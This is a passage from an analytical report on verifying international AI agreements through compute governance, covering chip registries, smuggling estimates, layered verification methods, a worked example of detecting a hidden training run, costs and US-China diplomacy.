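Few companies would have to supply production records. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Each type of chip uses a known amount of it, so comparing the memory makers' sales with the reported number of chips could reveal under-reporting.

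A registry would follow each chip through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. The registry would also have to cover chips that owners say they have scrapped. If owners reported 2% of 20 million chips as broken, the verifier would need proof that those 400,000 chips had been destroyed.

Epoch AI has the best public accounts of chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

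A million H100s would draw about 1,000 MW and could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, so this limit alone would not enforce any of the proposed treaty thresholds. It is useful in combination with satellite searches, because to keep every site below 10 MW, the operator would have to divide the million chips among at least 100 sites, each with its own staff and power supply. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a scenario for an AI agreement, gives a similar median for a secret project, 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection.

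Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten use that share, but it is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites by August 2026, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

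This is rapid progress for a group working from public sources, although most of the owners weren't trying to hide. The accounts would be less reassuring if a known owner wanted to cheat, because moving 1% of the 15.7 million traced chips to a secret site would supply it with 157,000 chips. A registry therefore has to record locations as well as owners, and the verifier has to check the locations, for example with the timed replies described earlier.

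### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes these accounts less reliable because the records may still show the first legal buyer after the chip has gone elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

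Most of these chips may be in ordinary commercial use. But their owners have a reason to conceal them from foreign governments, and the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. It could therefore sign an agreement in good faith and still submit an incomplete declaration. If each chip used as much power as an H100, 660,000 of them would fill 66 sites of 10 MW.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes customs data among the ways to find unauthorised data centres, but such records seem to capture only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade and company data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS also found Chinese universities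 and research institutions paying about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips, or less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

American investigators have also hidden location trackers in some AI chip shipments, according to two unnamed people cited in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The trackers can follow a shipment to its destination and help prosecutors build a case. But investigators use them only on shipments they already suspect, so the trackers can't show how many other shipments were diverted.

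## Combining the methods: what could be ready, when and at what cost

Every method described so far has at least one known weakness. An operator might extract the key that signs a chip's reports, train in secret while the verifier records reference readings for its sensors, or keep a hidden site too small for satellites to recognise. Designers therefore combine methods, so that an operator has to defeat several at once. This works best when each method has a different weakness.

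### Six layers of evidence

The most detailed plan comes from Baker and colleagues, who break an agreement down into four claims for the verifier to check:

- The declared work took place as the operator described it.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large jobs.
- The operator has no large hidden cluster.

They then group the methods into six layers. Each layer relies on one kind of evidence and, if fully built, could check all four claims on its own.

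| Layer | Evidence | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work | Someone extracts a key or finds a flaw in the chip |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Traffic bypasses the taps |
| Analog sensors and re-execution | Power or current, plus repeats of declared work | Hidden work resembles declared work |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who choose to report a violation | Employees are loyal or afraid |
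| Interviews | Employees who reveal a violation by accident | Employees lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | The operator keeps its secret |

The real detection rate is that of the weakest check. If a verifier catches 99% of hidden jobs on declared chips but only half of all hidden clusters, a sensible operator who wants to cheat will build a hidden cluster, and the real rate is 50%. An operator could also split a violation between declared and hidden chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at, say, half the limit in the agreement.

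The network taps in this plan sit deeper inside the data centre than the recorder Cankaya and colleagues designed for its edge. Ideally they would record the traffic between individual GPUs, but those links carry terabytes a second and use proprietary hardware that someone would have to redesign. Links between servers are easier to tap, but one tap could still fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. As of 2025, no one had worked out how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only its declared program.

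### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

People can provide evidence before any of this equipment exists. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, five protect whistleblowers and four use interviews or human intelligence, while only three include re-running declared work.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. An inspector can see that a chip is in its rack but not what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that, where nobody can verify what chips are computing, the operator switch them off and the verifier check that they stay off.

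Employees may know what the chips are computing, but an operator can monitor their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier guard an office near the operator's, and that the operator regularly send relevant employees there. All visits would be the same length, so that a long conversation would not expose a whistleblower.

An employee can help without knowing about any violation. The operator would load some of its declarations onto a computer, and the employee would read those about their own work and say whether they were true. A representative of each side would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. The verifier would take away a hash of the declarations to confirm that the operator had made the same ones elsewhere.

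Paying whistleblowers might encourage reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays them 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A verifier could discourage false accusations by paying only after independent confirmation. It could also offer asylum, which may matter more than money to someone reporting their own government.

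Developing frontier AI has so far involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a secret project could use a smaller, more loyal team, and AI systems that write code will reduce the number of people needed. Some people would still have to run the building, order parts and give instructions.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the operator's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained its evidence, which makes it hard for other members of an agreement to judge an accusation.

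### An operator that diverts 5% of a cluster

Suppose an operator declares that 100,000 H100s are all doing inference and secretly trains a model on 5,000 of them. At the training speed assumed earlier, the 5,000 chips would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. The table gives rough estimates of how soon each kind of evidence could reveal the run if the method worked as designed.

| Evidence | First sign | Time to notice |
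|---|---|---|
| Current probes | Thousands of chips in alarm together | Under a minute |
| Network taps between servers | Regular bursts of training updates | Minutes to hours |
| Workload certificates | No certificates for 5% of chip-hours | One day, with daily reports |
| Re-execution, if the operator invents records | A result that does not match | Six days, at ten checks a day |
| Re-execution, if all records are true | None | Never |
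| Total energy use | None | Never |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | An account that contradicts the declaration | Weeks or months |
| National intelligence | An informant or intercepted order | Unpredictable |

The estimate for current probes relies on Kimpson's test of one H200, in which the median delay was three seconds. If the false-alarm rates from that test held across 100,000 chips, between about 30 and 1,750 chips would be giving a false alarm at any moment. Training on 5,000 chips would add another 5,000 alarms, which would be easy to see. If a disguise hid the training on nine chips out of ten, only 500 extra alarms would remain, and the verifier might attribute those to a software update.

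How well re-execution works depends on how the operator lies. If it invents answers to account for the 5,000 chips, 5% of its records are false, and 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one. But if it can run its work about 5% more efficiently than it admits, it could do all the declared work on the other 95,000 chips and claim to have used 100,000. Every record would then be true, so the operator would pass every check.

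Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how efficiently the chips could have done the declared work and treating any extra chip-hours as unexplained. The estimate would have to be very precise to reveal a 5% difference, because AI chips use from under 1% to about 90% of their capacity, depending on the work and the software.

Measuring total energy use wouldn't help detect the hidden run either. The run would use about 2% of the cluster's rated capacity, while the lowest bound Kimpson and colleagues calculated for an A100 was 3%, even with re-execution and a trusted sensor for idle power.

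If the verifier had no probes, taps or certificates, and the operator kept truthful records, detection would depend on employees exposing the secret. Suppose 50 employees know about the run, each visits the verifier's office once every 90 days, and each visit has a 2% chance of exposing it. About 32 of them would visit during the 58 days, which gives a 48% chance of detection. With 200 employees the chance would be 93%, and with ten it would be 12%. The 2% is an assumption, and it could be much lower for a loyal team.

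The operator could instead move the 5,000 chips to another building. Cameras might show the removal, and inspectors who looked for 59 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If nobody tracked the chips, the verifier would have to find a site of about 5 MW. Nobody has tested Clymer's satellite program on sites of that size.

After an alarm, the verifier could ask for an explanation, then check the suspicious racks more intensively, then demand access to information that is normally secret. In an extreme case, it could ask the operator to switch chips off during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, a one-day pause would cost $240,000 for 5,000 chips and $4.8 million for all 100,000.

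If the verifier gave the operator one week to explain and allowed two weeks for an investigation, an alarm on the first day would leave about five weeks to stop the run. If the first sign came from an interview six weeks in, the operator would finish the run before the investigation ended.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

If three layers each miss 20% of violations, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that all three together miss only 0.8%. That is correct only if the layers fail independently. In general, the chance that layers $A$ and $B$ both miss a violation is

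$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that $B$ misses a violation that $A$ has already missed. This can be much higher than $B$'s overall miss rate.

Suppose that 10% of operators have found a weakness that defeats all three layers. Against everyone else, each layer misses 11.1% of violations, so its overall miss rate is still 20%. The chance that all three miss is now

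$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.111^3 \approx 0.101$$

or about 10%, more than twelve times the 0.8% from simple multiplication. Measuring each layer separately would not reveal the difference.

These methods are likely to share weaknesses. Network taps, sensors and re-execution might all send their data to the same trusted cluster, where a single backdoor could hide evidence collected by all three. Whistleblowing, interviews and spying become less effective if only a few closely watched people know the secret. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but the three that rely on people seem likely to fail together more often than that description suggests.

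Layers can also strengthen one another. An operator that wants to defeat a technical check needs engineers to design the attack and staff to carry it out, and any of them might reveal it. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally leaves a paper trail and requires approval from several people. A red team, a group hired to break the system, should attack all the layers at once, because testing them separately would miss both their shared weaknesses and the ways they reinforce one another.

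Adding layers also adds false alarms. If three independent layers each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, at least one will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. Waiting for two layers to agree would cut that rate to about 0.03%. But if each layer misses 20% of violations, the verifier would then miss 10.4% of them instead of 0.8%. A sensible compromise is to ask questions after one alarm and require a second source before making an accusation.

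### One mutually verified data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 proposal by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, relies on fewer parts. It would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build one data centre, verified by all sides, where sensitive analysis could take place without revealing the data to any side.

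Three assumptions are deliberately chosen to make the problem difficult. The first is that training spread over many data centres will work almost as well as training in one, so small sites need checking too. The second is that algorithms will improve quickly. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a future treaty may have to cover.

Narrow-purpose devices should be easier to inspect than AI chips, and if the complicated analysis is done in one place, rivals have to secure only that site. But if a state could falsify the site's results, good evidence from every other data centre would be worthless. The operator's employees, national intelligence and a second, separately built site could reduce that risk.

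Harack and colleagues also compare how easily states could verify different kinds of agreement. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal, and that rules on what data centres compute were not verifiable in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of agreements on AI-enabled weapons to improve little in that time and remain limited.

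### Estimates of time and cost

The published estimates predate most of the experiments, so it is possible to see how some of them have held up.

| Method | Published estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Ready at once (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) | Weakened: smugglers allegedly fooled inspectors with replica servers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues, 2025) | Experience comes from other fields |
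| Guard processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) | Petrie and Aarne estimated two to four years |
| Recognising work from power use | Difficult against a state (Scher and Thiergart) | Mixed: 97% accuracy on ordinary work, but 48–88% detection of the hardest new disguise |
| Counting operations from power use | Possible with small errors, after more research (Baker and colleagues) | Weakened: the same energy can pay for very different amounts of work |
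| Repeating inference exactly | Feasible (Baker and colleagues) | Supported on fixed hardware with suitable software |
| Security features in AI chips | Probably not robust (Baker and colleagues) | Supported by physical attacks on confidential computing |
| Rules on data-centre computing | Five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Most parts are still designs or small tests |

The biggest change concerns power measurements. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that a verifier could classify work from power use if a state was trying to cheat, but they thought temporary access to the operator's code might help by providing correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's signature check used such examples and supports that idea, but it was tested on only one chip and against an opponent who did not adapt to the detector.

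The estimates of two years for a guard processor and five years for a whole system both assume that someone funds serious work from the start, so when either would be ready depends on when that work begins. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research, and say that work on guard processors and mutually trusted data centres must begin early.

At $30,000 a chip, the 100 GPUs for a small trusted cluster would cost $3 million, excluding the building, guards and other equipment. Replacing insecure AI chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Sensors avoid this expense because they work with existing chips.

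Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' questions and the model's answers for a month would cost about 0.01% as much as processing them with a large model. Privacy is the harder problem, because the records could include medical or military secrets. Customers could keep their own records, or the verifier could use the hashes to choose a random sample of records to keep and let the operator delete the rest.

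A narrower agreement would cost less to verify. If states limited only the number of chips each could own, the verifier would have to look for undeclared chips but not check what the declared ones did. If a rule only required a company to run the model it claimed to run, re-execution might be enough. A ban on certain kinds of training is harder to verify because the verifier has to show that no such training took place.

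Delay also makes verification harder, because a forbidden capability needs fewer chips as chips and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could prevent such a capability forever. They see verification as a way to gain time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### Trust between rival states

The operator has to let the verifier's equipment into its building, and either side could use that equipment to cheat. The verifier might hide a spying device in a sensor, while the operator might alter the sensor to give false readings.

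Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published designs, perhaps developed jointly. Each party could then check the designs for flaws, and none could put a weakness in another's equipment without having the same weakness in its own.

A published design doesn't show what is inside a particular device. The host could take some devices apart, choosing them at random so that the verifier could not prepare them specially. This would protect well against widespread sabotage but poorly against a single well-placed bug. Suppose the verifier delivers 1,100 sensors and the host dismantles 100. If 55 of the 1,100 contain a spying device, the host has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, but if only one does, the chance is 9%.

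Keeping the sensors off the internet and reading them only on site would stop a bug from sending secrets over the network, but someone would still have to check what the inspectors took off the site.

In a trusted cluster, the two sides could divide the security work. The verifier would supply and guard the computers so the operator could not falsify the results. The operator would control the space around them, search people as they left, and block radio signals with a metal enclosure. It would also limit the size of each result, since even a few kilobytes could contain a valuable algorithm.

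Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret, because publishing everything would help an operator prepare for the tests. Harack and colleagues list keeping the infrastructure transparent and the test content secret among their best practices. This division seems reasonable, since the operator needs to know what a device can record and send, but not which questions the verifier will ask.

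States also have to decide who does the verifying. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the IAEA checks many countries' nuclear sites. A neutral organisation may have less reason to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, a national office could hire foreign citizens to conduct the interviews.

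### Who is asking for verification, and who pays

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but the steps they announced in 2026 fall well short of inspecting each other's chips. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out export controls on chips. Later that month, the two countries agreed on an incident channel and a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

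An incident channel depends on each state choosing to report its own problems. Even such a channel was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use talks in Shenzhen that month to work out how to warn each other and share methods for testing advanced AI. Shared tests could later help with verification, since a verifier needs an agreed way to judge whether a model follows the rules.

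Meanwhile, competition over chips continued. VOA also reported that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China objected to exclusive groups of countries. Verification would require the rivals to share much more information about those supply chains, including production records and perhaps chip designs.

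Researchers are preparing for a more ambitious agreement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify. They argue that verification could allow the countries to cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks.

Verification could also help American companies sell more AI chips. Baker and colleagues point out that US export controls block harmless uses of these chips along with military ones. If the United States could verify how foreign buyers used the chips, it might replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules.

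Philanthropists have paid for much of the early work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $4.1 million in grants for guard-processor research in 2024. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced a programme that it expected would spend $2–10 million on hardware mechanisms, including some for purposes other than verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes and DARPA, the US military's research agency, could also fund the work, and that NIST, the US standards agency, could run a contest to break the resulting designs.

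Together the two philanthropic programmes total about $6–14 million, the price of 200 to 470 H100s. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a guard processor and its software would take 50 to 80 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that is $10–16 million, excluding the tamper-proof enclosure.
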